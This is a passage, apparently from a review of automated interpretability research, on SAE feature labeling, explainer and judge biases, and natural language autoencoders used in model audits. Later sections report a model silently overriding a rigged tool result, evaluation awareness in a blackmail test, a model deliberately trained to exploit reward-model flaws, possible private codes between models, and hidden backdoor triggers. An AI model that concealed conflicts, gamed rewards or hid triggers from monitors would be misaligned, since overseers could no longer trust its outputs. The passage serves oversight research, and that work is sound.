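In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues give detailed support for Méloux and colleagues' warning about plausible explanations for random networks. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether a label identifies the right tokens.

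The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did worse in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also mention two earlier studies that found a clear gap, one on single-layer language models and one on chess-playing models. The similarity therefore appears in the kind of model that researchers usually want to label, but not in every model.

Another control helps explain the result. The team took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, with new random numbers every time the token appeared. The network therefore received a different input for the word "stop" each time. The explainer still wrote labels for the resulting features, but those labels scored close to chance.

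If the explainer had simply invented meanings for the random networks, those labels should have failed too. They passed because a random network still treats the same word in a consistent way. Let *z* be a list of the simple patterns present in the input, nearly all of them zero, and let the columns of *D* be the directions that represent them. If the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz* plus some noise, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

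*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise

Multiplication changes the directions but not the list *z*, so an SAE may still be able to find *z*. Real layers do more than multiply, but in toy experiments, Heap's team found signs that random layers preserve such patterns and may even make them sparser. The team didn't settle which effect matters more.

The team also measured how many different tokens a feature responds to. If *p*ₜ is token *t*'s share of the feature's total activation on its top examples, the entropy is

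*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

A feature that responds only to "stop" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features become more abstract. In the random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. Many of the random models' features probably stand for single words, so a label such as "the word 'stop'" would be correct for a feature of that kind.

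The result is therefore only weak evidence against the accuracy of the labels. It does undermine the inference that a high average score proves an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues draw the same distinction, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE and left the network, Gemma 2 2B, unchanged. GPT-4o mini labeled 200 features from each SAE and used the labels to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. It sorted correctly 90% of the time on average with labels for a normal SAE, and 88% of the time with labels for an SAE with "soft-frozen" decoder directions, which had to stay close to their random starting points.

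But soft-frozen directions aren't very random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees and reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting one. Two random directions in this network, which has 2,304 dimensions, almost never have a similarity above 0.1, so the soft-frozen directions had plenty of room to learn. Training could also freely adjust the encoder, which determines which passages activate each feature, and the labels describe those passages.

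The version with a random, frozen encoder is a stricter test of labeling. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so scores did fall when the activation patterns were close to random. Some of the labels that still scored well were abstract, probably because even a random combination of a trained network's activations can pick up some of what the network has learned. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs.

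A simpler control is to test a label on the wrong feature. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a language model labeled SAE features, neurons and random directions, then wrote five passages from each label. When each unit was tested on passages written for a different unit's label, the success rates were 36–66% for neurons and random directions, compared with 2–4% for SAE features. The neurons and random directions were active on almost any text, so a passage would often activate them even if the label was wrong.

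## Experiments that swap the explainer model

A language model that labels features may have blind spots that carry over into its labels. Scoring the labels against real activations offers some protection. If an explainer misses part of what a feature responds to, its label should predict the feature's activity less well, and swapping in another explainer should show which of the two misses more.

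This protection fails if the test passages don't contain the missed pattern. It can also fail if the explainer and the scorer read a vague label the same way.

### How a missed pattern stays hidden

A hypothetical feature activates on words for postponing an event and on commands that pause a program, such as "sleep(5)". The commands appear in only 4% of the passages that activate it. An explainer with a blind spot for code would label the feature "words for moving an event to a later time".

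Suppose this label is right about every passage except those with code. In a detection test with 50 activating passages, its score depends on how many of them contain code:

| Activating passages with code | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 50 | 96% | 98% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 75% |

A random sample would contain two such passages on average, and none 13% of the time. A loss of two points is easy to mistake for noise. A test with as much code as prose would make the error obvious, but a researcher would need to suspect the blind spot before building that test.

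Vague wording can also hide an error. Suppose the explainer writes only "delays". Most people would apply that label to trains that always run late, which don't activate the feature. A scorer built on the same model might take "delays" to mean postponements, as the explainer did, and correctly reject the late trains. The label would score well even though it misleads people.

A scorer that shares the explainer's blind spot for code wouldn't recognize "sleep(5)" as a match even for a label that mentioned paused programs, so a more complete label would score no higher.

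### Two explainers and one scorer

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini. Each labeled roughly 250 SAE features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using the same instructions and the same ten top-activating passages per feature. Gemini Flash then scored all the labels by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the passages that fit a label are also the ones with the highest activations.

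The team measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

Here σ²(between) is the variance between features, and σ²(within) is the variance among one feature's scores when some part of the method changes. If the standard deviation is 0.2 between features and 0.1 within a feature when the explainer is swapped, the ICC is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. The team treats values of at least 0.75 as good and those below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when one feature's scores vary as much as the scores of different features.

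Separate experiments changed the explainer, the wording of the label, the collection of text, and the draw of examples. Each draw took ten passages at random from a feature's top 100. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
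| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |

On every metric except fuzzing, drawing new examples changed the scores much more than switching the explainer did. Scores can change between draws even when the label stays the same. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws led to the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The team attributes such differences to the test passages.

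The ICCs for the explainer swap may therefore be too high. Both explainers' labels were presumably scored on the same test passages, so an easy set for one feature would have raised both of its scores. In the ICC, that increase counts as a lasting difference between features.

Detection scores have the highest ICCs when the explainer is swapped, but they cover a narrow range. With ten activating and ten inactive passages, a single answer changes a score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation across features. The paper's overlap figures imply that only one of the ten best-scoring Pythia features under one explainer was also in the top ten under the other, compared with an average of 0.4 for two random sets of ten. Ties probably explain much of this low overlap, because many features must have exactly the same score.

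Scores would also be stable if the scorer hardly used the labels. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) controls for this by training a small language model to predict which tokens activate a feature, once with the feature's label and once with the label left blank. The second version's performance on new features can't come from the labels. Without such a control, a high ICC across explainers could mean either that the labels are equally good or that they barely matter.

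### Misses that explainers share

Swapping explainers reveals a blind spot only if one explainer has it and the other doesn't. If Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini both miss the code passages of the invented feature, both labels lose the same two points. This can raise the ICC, because a low score under both explainers looks like a stable property of the feature.

The team chose two small commercial models of similar capability and expected little difference between them. The models' developers probably trained both on much of the same public web text, so both may have picked up the same habits. The explainers also saw the same ten passages, so neither label could reflect a trigger missing from them. The team says it measured whether scores are consistent, not whether they are valid. By contrast, researchers had planted exceptions in the FIND benchmark, so they could see that GPT-4 failed to mention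 them.

Comparing the wording of the labels doesn't help much either, because labels with different meanings can score almost as high as labels from the two explainers, which had an average cosine similarity of about 0.85. One Apertus feature received labels about headings, phrase endings, passive verbs and assembly code, depending on the text collection, and the average similarity among those was still 0.81.

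Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, treat agreement between explainers as a sign of reliability. Their tool helps researchers check 16,384 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, each labeled by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. If group *k* has a total weight of *W*ₖ and contains phrases from *E*ₖ of the *N* explainers,

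consensus = (1/*N*) Σₖ *W*ₖ (*E*ₖ − 1) / (*N* − 1)

Suppose all three explainers give the invented feature the label "moving an event to a later time". The consensus is 1, even though all three missed the code. If one of them adds the phrase "commands that pause a program", its label becomes more complete, but the consensus falls to 0.83 and the feature looks less reliable.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share biases, so the tool also shows three scores for each label, but the scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, is itself one of the explainers. The researcher also looks for a pattern in the activating passages before reading the labels, which is a better safeguard. The researcher can then mark a feature "Missed Syntax" if the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending, or "Missed Context" if they omit a topic or tone. This can expose an error common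 to all three explainers if the pattern appears in the feature's 20 passages and the researcher notices it.

### Judges that favor their own family

A scorer is especially likely to share an explainer's errors if both are the same model or belong to the same family. A related risk is self-preference, in which a model rates its own text too highly. This is well documented for models used to judge between answers to general questions.

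Measuring it requires separating bias from quality, because a judge may prefer its own answer for the good reason that the answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with gold judgments, which stand in for the answers' true quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared different judges of the same answers instead. Models from four families judged pairs of answers in 9,312 trials, and no model judged its own output. For each family *f*,

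lift = *P*(*f*, *f*) − average of *P*(*j*, *f*) over the other three judge families *j*

where *P*(*j*, *c*) is the share of comparisons that judge family *j* awards to answers from family *c*, with ties counted as half:

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
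| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading. The Yi judge would have looked unbiased because Yi's answers were relatively weak, even though it supported them more than the other judges did.

Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Judges assigned text from their own model family about twice the probability per token that they assigned text from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity caused the effect.

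Other studies find family preference but disagree about which judges have it. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own family, even after controlling for quality, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied medical answers, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

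None of these judges scored feature labels. A scorer has to use a label to predict real activations, rather than just pick an answer. Kim and colleagues argue that this reduces the bias, and they are probably right, because preferring a label doesn't make predictions from it more accurate. But a scorer may still understand labels from its own model family better, as in the "delays" example, and those labels would then score higher.

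The explainer swap is a weak test because Gemini Flash scored both its own labels and GPT-4o mini's. One sentence in the paper's appendix describes the scorer as a different model, but the rest of the paper names Gemini Flash. On simulation, Gemini Flash's labels averaged 0.740 for Pythia and 0.672 for Apertus, while GPT-4o mini's averaged 0.753 and 0.709. On detection, the two sets of labels were within 0.01 of each other for both Pythia and Apertus.

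Gemini Flash showed no obvious preference for its own labels. But GPT-4o mini may have written better labels, and a small preference by Gemini Flash for its own could have hidden part of that lead. GPT-4o mini also tended to write longer labels. When the team limited both explainers to ten words, simulation scores for Apertus fell, so length may have contributed to GPT-4o mini's lead on Apertus.

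Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly tied, but this result has the same limitation because Llama also scored the labels. A proper test would have models from every family score every family's labels, then calculate the lift as Awuni's team did.

### Models that label their own features

A model can be used to explain its own features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests the "privileged access hypothesis", which holds that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

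Like SAEExplainer, these explainers work from a feature's direction instead of example passages. The team inserted the direction into the explainer as if it were a word, then trained the explainer to respond with the feature's label from Neuronpedia. Where the target model's internal format differed from the explainer's, the team also trained a projection, a matrix that converts vectors from the first format to the second.

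The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and the test covered 1,550 SAE features that the explainers had not seen in training. The table gives three scores out of 100. The first is GPT-4.1 mini's rating of how closely each label matches Neuronpedia's, and the second is the simulation score. The third is a simulation score for descriptions of full activations, meaning the model's entire internal state at one token. The similarity column shows how closely each explainer's activity follows the target's along the same SAE directions:

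| Source of the label | Similarity to the target | Match with Neuronpedia | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | – | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89% | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained projection | 54% | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random initial projection | – | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
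| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | – | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Neuronpedia | – | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The target model explained itself better than Qwen explained it on every measure. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, also did worse than the target on full activations, and on every measure when its projection started from random numbers. But Llama 3 8B, the target's predecessor, did about as well as the target. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internals, which means closely related models have "privileged access" too.

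A smaller experiment with Gemma 2 9B as the target model supports the same conclusion. Gemma's own labels scored 43 for their match with Neuronpedia, compared with 57 for labels from its instruction-tuned version and 34 for labels from Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of Llama's advantage may just be that the vectors are in a format it already knows. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama had reached 71% of its final match with Neuronpedia, while Qwen had reached 35% of its own. Qwen may have needed the extra examples to learn how to read Llama's vectors. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar trained explainer can label features from other language models with a lightweight adapter, which also suggests that the difficulty is partly due to format.

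The experiment doesn't show whether a model's blind spots affect its labels. A model might interpret its own vectors well and still fail to describe an unusual pattern. The published scores are averages over all kinds of features, so they can't show whether an explainer does badly on features related to grammar, code or a particular language.

### An audit of 100 failures

Trained explainers could also inherit blind spots from their training labels. The target model's labels for its own features scored slightly higher on simulation than the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on (45.1 against 43.3), which is possible because random errors in training labels tend to cancel out. But if Neuronpedia's labels consistently omitted grammatical patterns, that error would not cancel out, and explainers trained on them would probably omit those patterns too.

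The team audited 100 cases in which the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, had given the trained explainer's label a score of zero. It traced 43.5% of these to noisy or incorrect Neuronpedia labels, 27% to errors by the explainer, and 11% to errors by the judge. Another 18% involved features that were active too rarely to describe well.

One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label was about computational and algorithmic terms. The trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts but received a score of zero.

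The team looked only at cases where the two labels clashed, so the 43.5% is not Neuronpedia's overall error rate. The audit also couldn't find errors that both labels shared, because the judge gives similar labels a high score.

The judge is only moderately reliable. A person who compared 100 pairs of labels agreed with the judge on 64 and made the opposite choice on three. On most of the other 33, either the person or the judge probably found a small difference where the other found a tie.

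### Languages

To find a particular blind spot, researchers have to vary the relevant kind of input. Karne (2026) varied the language in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic scripts, and software can convert one into the other without changing the words.

Karne selected SAE features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both the English version of a sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. A feature labeled "diseases and conditions" should then be active on the same sentence in Serbian. The table shows how often features failed to activate, using labels written by Claude Sonnet:

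| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In the later layer, features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. This probably overstates the gap, because Karne chose features that were already active on the English and Russian sentences. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have that problem. Karne also checked activations only at the last token of each sentence, so some features that seemed to miss Serbian may have been active earlier in the sentence.

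The results were nearly the same with labels from Gemini Flash Lite, and Karne concludes that the failure lies in the features rather than in either labeler. That is plausible, but the agreement between labelers is weak evidence for it, because the miss rate measures whether a feature is active, regardless of its label. The labels only helped to select the features, and removing that step made no clear difference to the results, so almost any two labelers would have produced similar rates.

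Both explainers left the same limitation out of their labels for one feature, which Claude labeled "Olympic athletes" and Gemini labeled "Olympic athletes and comebacks". The feature was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

That omission could reflect a shared blind spot or a lack of evidence. An explainer can't report that a feature ignores Serbian Cyrillic unless its examples include Serbian text on which the feature is inactive. Karne suggests taking examples from several languages but didn't test whether this improves the labels. If explainers still omitted the limitation when given such examples, that would be much stronger evidence of a blind spot.

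### Code, sensitive topics and recurring themes

For code, there are only a few suggestive examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* lists the labels Gemini Flash gave four features, with separate labels based on general web text, Wikipedia and code from GitHub. Three of the four features received labels about assembly language when the examples came from GitHub, but labels about things such as product descriptions, headings or passive verbs when they came from the other sources.

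Gemini Flash may tend to describe code by its programming language and miss what the highlighted tokens have in common. But the GitHub sample may have contained a lot of assembly code, or the features may really respond to assembly. The paper doesn't include GPT-4o mini's labels for these features, so the examples don't show whether another explainer would have done better.

Developers train models to be cautious about violence, sex and abuse, and that caution could make labels for such features vague or euphemistic. If so, labels would be weakest on features that matter to safety researchers. This concern seems to rest on argument alone. Researchers sometimes work around a suspected weakness without measuring how it affects the labels, as with the text-only explainer used for chest X-rays.

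There is also little direct evidence that labels lean toward themes common in an explainer's training. Kim and colleagues say that explainers bring different priors and linguistic biases and often contradict each other. This is reasonable, but contradictory labels could also come from different inputs. In their data, Llama did not receive the same set of examples as the other two explainers.

Researchers could test for such themes by giving several explainers passages drawn at random from many features, so that the passages share no common pattern. Labels that an explainer keeps repeating in this test would be its defaults. GPT-4o gave 17 radiology features the same label, which may be one of these defaults. Researchers could then check whether the same defaults are unusually common among the explainer's labels for real features. Linking the defaults to the explainer's training would require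 a model with public training data, which rules out GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Claude.

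## Automated labeling in current model audits

In most of the studies so far, an explainer wrote a label once, from a fixed set of examples, and researchers tested it afterward. Newer systems test a label before finalizing it, and some describe a model's activity without using any example texts. AI companies use such descriptions to audit models for unwanted behavior, often before releasing them.

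Audits provide different evidence from experiments. When a description leads an auditor to suspect faulty training data, the auditor can check the data. But an audit leaves no record of what the descriptions missed, and published cases tend to be successes.

### Agents that test and revise their labels

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that labels SAE features by trial and error. It starts with ten top-activating passages from Neuronpedia and writes four hypotheses, including one about text that should not activate the feature. For each hypothesis, it writes a test text, runs the language model on it and measures the feature's activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries another text. Finally, it merges the accepted hypotheses into a label. The agent uses GPT-5 in every role.

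Neuronpedia labeled one feature of Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". An agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". An agent can deliberately write near misses like these to test a label.

Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with labels that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass by Neuronpedia's method. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from a label that activate the feature at more than half the strength of its top example. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on new passages. These are averages over four layers, with ten features per layer:

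| Model | Generative, single pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, single pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

This agent clearly benefited from its experiments, while Haklay's circuit agent gained little from its own. This agent's larger gain is in generative accuracy, which is close to what it optimizes, since it accepts a hypothesis when a text written from that hypothesis activates the feature.

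Like other generation scores, generative accuracy doesn't penalize narrow labels, and the agent's own tests have the same weakness. For the invented feature that responds to postponed events, the agent could accept the label "delays to trains and flights" after one successful test on a delayed train. To find the error, it would have to test a different kind of postponed event, such as a wedding.

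Han and colleagues report no human ratings. Some of the labels would be hard for people to use. One begins "m-final subword detector" and then lists combinations of a vowel and the letter "m" in order of how strongly they activate the feature.

*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to describe polysemantic neurons. It treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups, one per concept, and writes a separate description for each group.

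### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

At the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by running experiments on them. They also traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, then grouped the results into "modes", or distinct functions. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare "Tornado" mode.

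Tigges and colleagues evaluated the descriptions in four ways, using a judge model rather than a person. In detection, the judge used a description to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time against random text. But random text rarely shows that a label is too broad, as with the label "the word stop".

Mode classification distinguishes between a neuron's modes, which matters for neurons like the Colorado neuron. A description that left out "Tornado" would score only slightly lower on an ordinary detection test because that mode is rare.

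Simulation was the most demanding test because, like OpenAI's ablation score, it measured the effect on the model's output. The simulated activations recovered 73% of the repairable damage from switching off a neuron, though this result covers only strong activations. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage, of which at most 8 were repairable, a 73% recovery would be about 5.8 units.

In input synthesis, the judge used a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The description must therefore identify something that activates the neuron very strongly, but it could omit other triggers.

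The study's analysis of what neurons compute also includes random-direction baselines. The BERT study showed why human judgments need such controls, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that automated scores have a related limitation when they depend only weakly on what a network has learned. The 95% detection rate would be most informative alongside the detection rate for random directions.

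In a reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) says it is reasonable to expect some of this work to transfer to the leading companies' models, but notes that outsiders can't check because the architectures aren't public. They add that interpretability is supposed to help predict behavior in new situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

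### Using labels without checking them

Researchers who use published descriptions often have too many to check. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) studies how a model processes moral questions. Its neuron descriptions come from a system built by the research lab Transluce. The system generates several candidates per neuron, has a simulator predict activations from each, and keeps the best. It also groups neurons that are active together and gives each group a title, but it doesn't test the titles against any activations.

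The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify individual descriptions on their moral prompts. They use the descriptions only to classify activity, not to show that a neuron performs moral reasoning. This limit is sensible because a description can predict a neuron's activity on general text and still be misleading on moral dilemmas.

Some labels were apparently published without a person reading them. For example, Neuronpedia's explanation for one feature of Qwen3.5-4B begins "Let's analyze the provided lists to find a pattern for the neuron's behavior", which is from the explainer's working notes. A person would notice this mistake immediately, but a plausible wrong label is much harder to spot.

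In safety experiments by Shone and Dunlap, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search used descriptions to choose neurons for detecting harmful text. The chosen neurons generally detected it better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. But the selection also drew on top passages and output readouts, which can supply what a description leaves out, as with the "John" neuron.

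### Turning activations into text and back

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses a method that needs neither features nor example texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a model's entire internal state at one token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the target, the model under study. Training works as follows:

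1. The target reads a text, and the researchers record its activation vector *h* at one token in a middle or late layer.
2. The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with *h* inserted as if it were a word. It writes a description *z*, usually four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, the activation reconstructor, sees only *z* and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original vector.
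4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation vector. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

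This objective does not require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The team therefore trained both copies on summaries first. Claude Opus 4.5 read many texts up to a certain token and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. This stage alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the style of the summaries persisted through the later training.

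### Invented details

Because the two copies train together, they could develop a private code in which the wording carries information people can't see. If they did, rewording the descriptions should ruin the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. Most of the information is therefore in the ordinary meaning of the text.

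The descriptions are often partly false. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted their checkable claims about the input text and judged them. A substantial share were wrong, and that share stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. For a two-line poem about a rabbit, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt.

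Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one about a related topic worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The name of the wrong king, for example, probably still helps the reconstructor by identifying the dynasty, so training can reward false details that are roughly on topic.

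These checks cover only claims about the input text. Text can't confirm claims about what the model believes or plans, so the team tested some of them by changing the model's activations. At the end of the first line of the rabbit poem, the NLA's description suggested that Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The method worked only about half the time, but it shows that the description captured something that influences the output.

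### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate several odd behaviors. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. Across five transcripts with different languages, the descriptions referred to the eventual language early on and almost never to other foreign languages.

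The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This strongly supports the hypothesis, although retraining the model without those examples would test the cause more directly.

In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to calculate something with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this.

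The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The feature tracing supports the account of where 491 came from, but the interpretation of "deception" depends mostly on the researchers' judgment.

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. For each transcript, the team took descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses and flagged the transcript if a grader model found a reference to a test in any description.

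Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This check is less reassuring than it sounds, because each transcript gives the grader 50 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share *e* of descriptions, and its errors are independent, the share of ordinary transcripts it will flag is

1 − (1 − *e*)⁵⁰

With an error rate of 3% per description, 78% of ordinary coding transcripts would be flagged. Only two of 50 (4%) were, which implies an error rate of about 0.08% per description. Both of those transcripts were about designing evaluations. The ordinary transcripts are therefore better evidence than the hand grading that false alarms are rare.

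More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% on ordinary conversations.

The model's real belief cannot be observed, so the team checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. The measure rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several differences were within noise.

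The method also misses some cases where a model is aware of being tested. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, NLAs detected this awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. The fifty randomly sampled tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model expressed it, and even descriptions of neighboring tokens didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model believes it is in a test.

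### Finding a planted motive

A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how often NLAs help. The team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, which grades answers during training. This motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive.

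Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even those with other interpretability tools. SAE features pointed to individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not to the motive they shared. The NLA helped agents connect a habit to the motive but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

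Agents whose only tool was a search of the model's pretraining text often found the documents describing the reward model's flaws almost immediately, and giving them an NLA as well did not help.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. Because they adjusted the instructions using those reports, the match doesn't show how well the grader handles new ones.

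### When the describer is a copy of the model

The NLA in this experiment started as a copy of the model with the planted motive. That model had learned about the reward model's flaws from documents about a fictional Oxford study. None of these documents were in the NLA's training text, yet its descriptions sometimes named the study. A describer built from another model probably couldn't have named it. The earlier experiments on "privileged access" found a similar advantage for closely related models.

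But a copy can also mention the study from memory, even if the activation contains nothing about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't encode. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the reward model. This suggests that the references didn't come from memory alone. If they had, the choice of layer shouldn't have mattered so much.

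The difference is minor for an auditor looking for a hidden objective, because the information comes from the model under study either way. It matters much more when the auditor wants to know what the model was processing at a particular moment.

A copy may also share the target's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in an activation can't be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior may be unable to describe the trigger even if other methods can detect it. The verbalizer and the reconstructor would both start with the same limitation.

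The reconstruction error offers some protection, because leaving out information should make the estimate worse. But an FVE of 0.8 still leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and if the trigger accounts for 0.5% of the variance, omitting it lowers the FVE by only about 0.005, too little to notice. An error in the earlier detection example was hard to see for the same reason, since only a small share of the passages were code.

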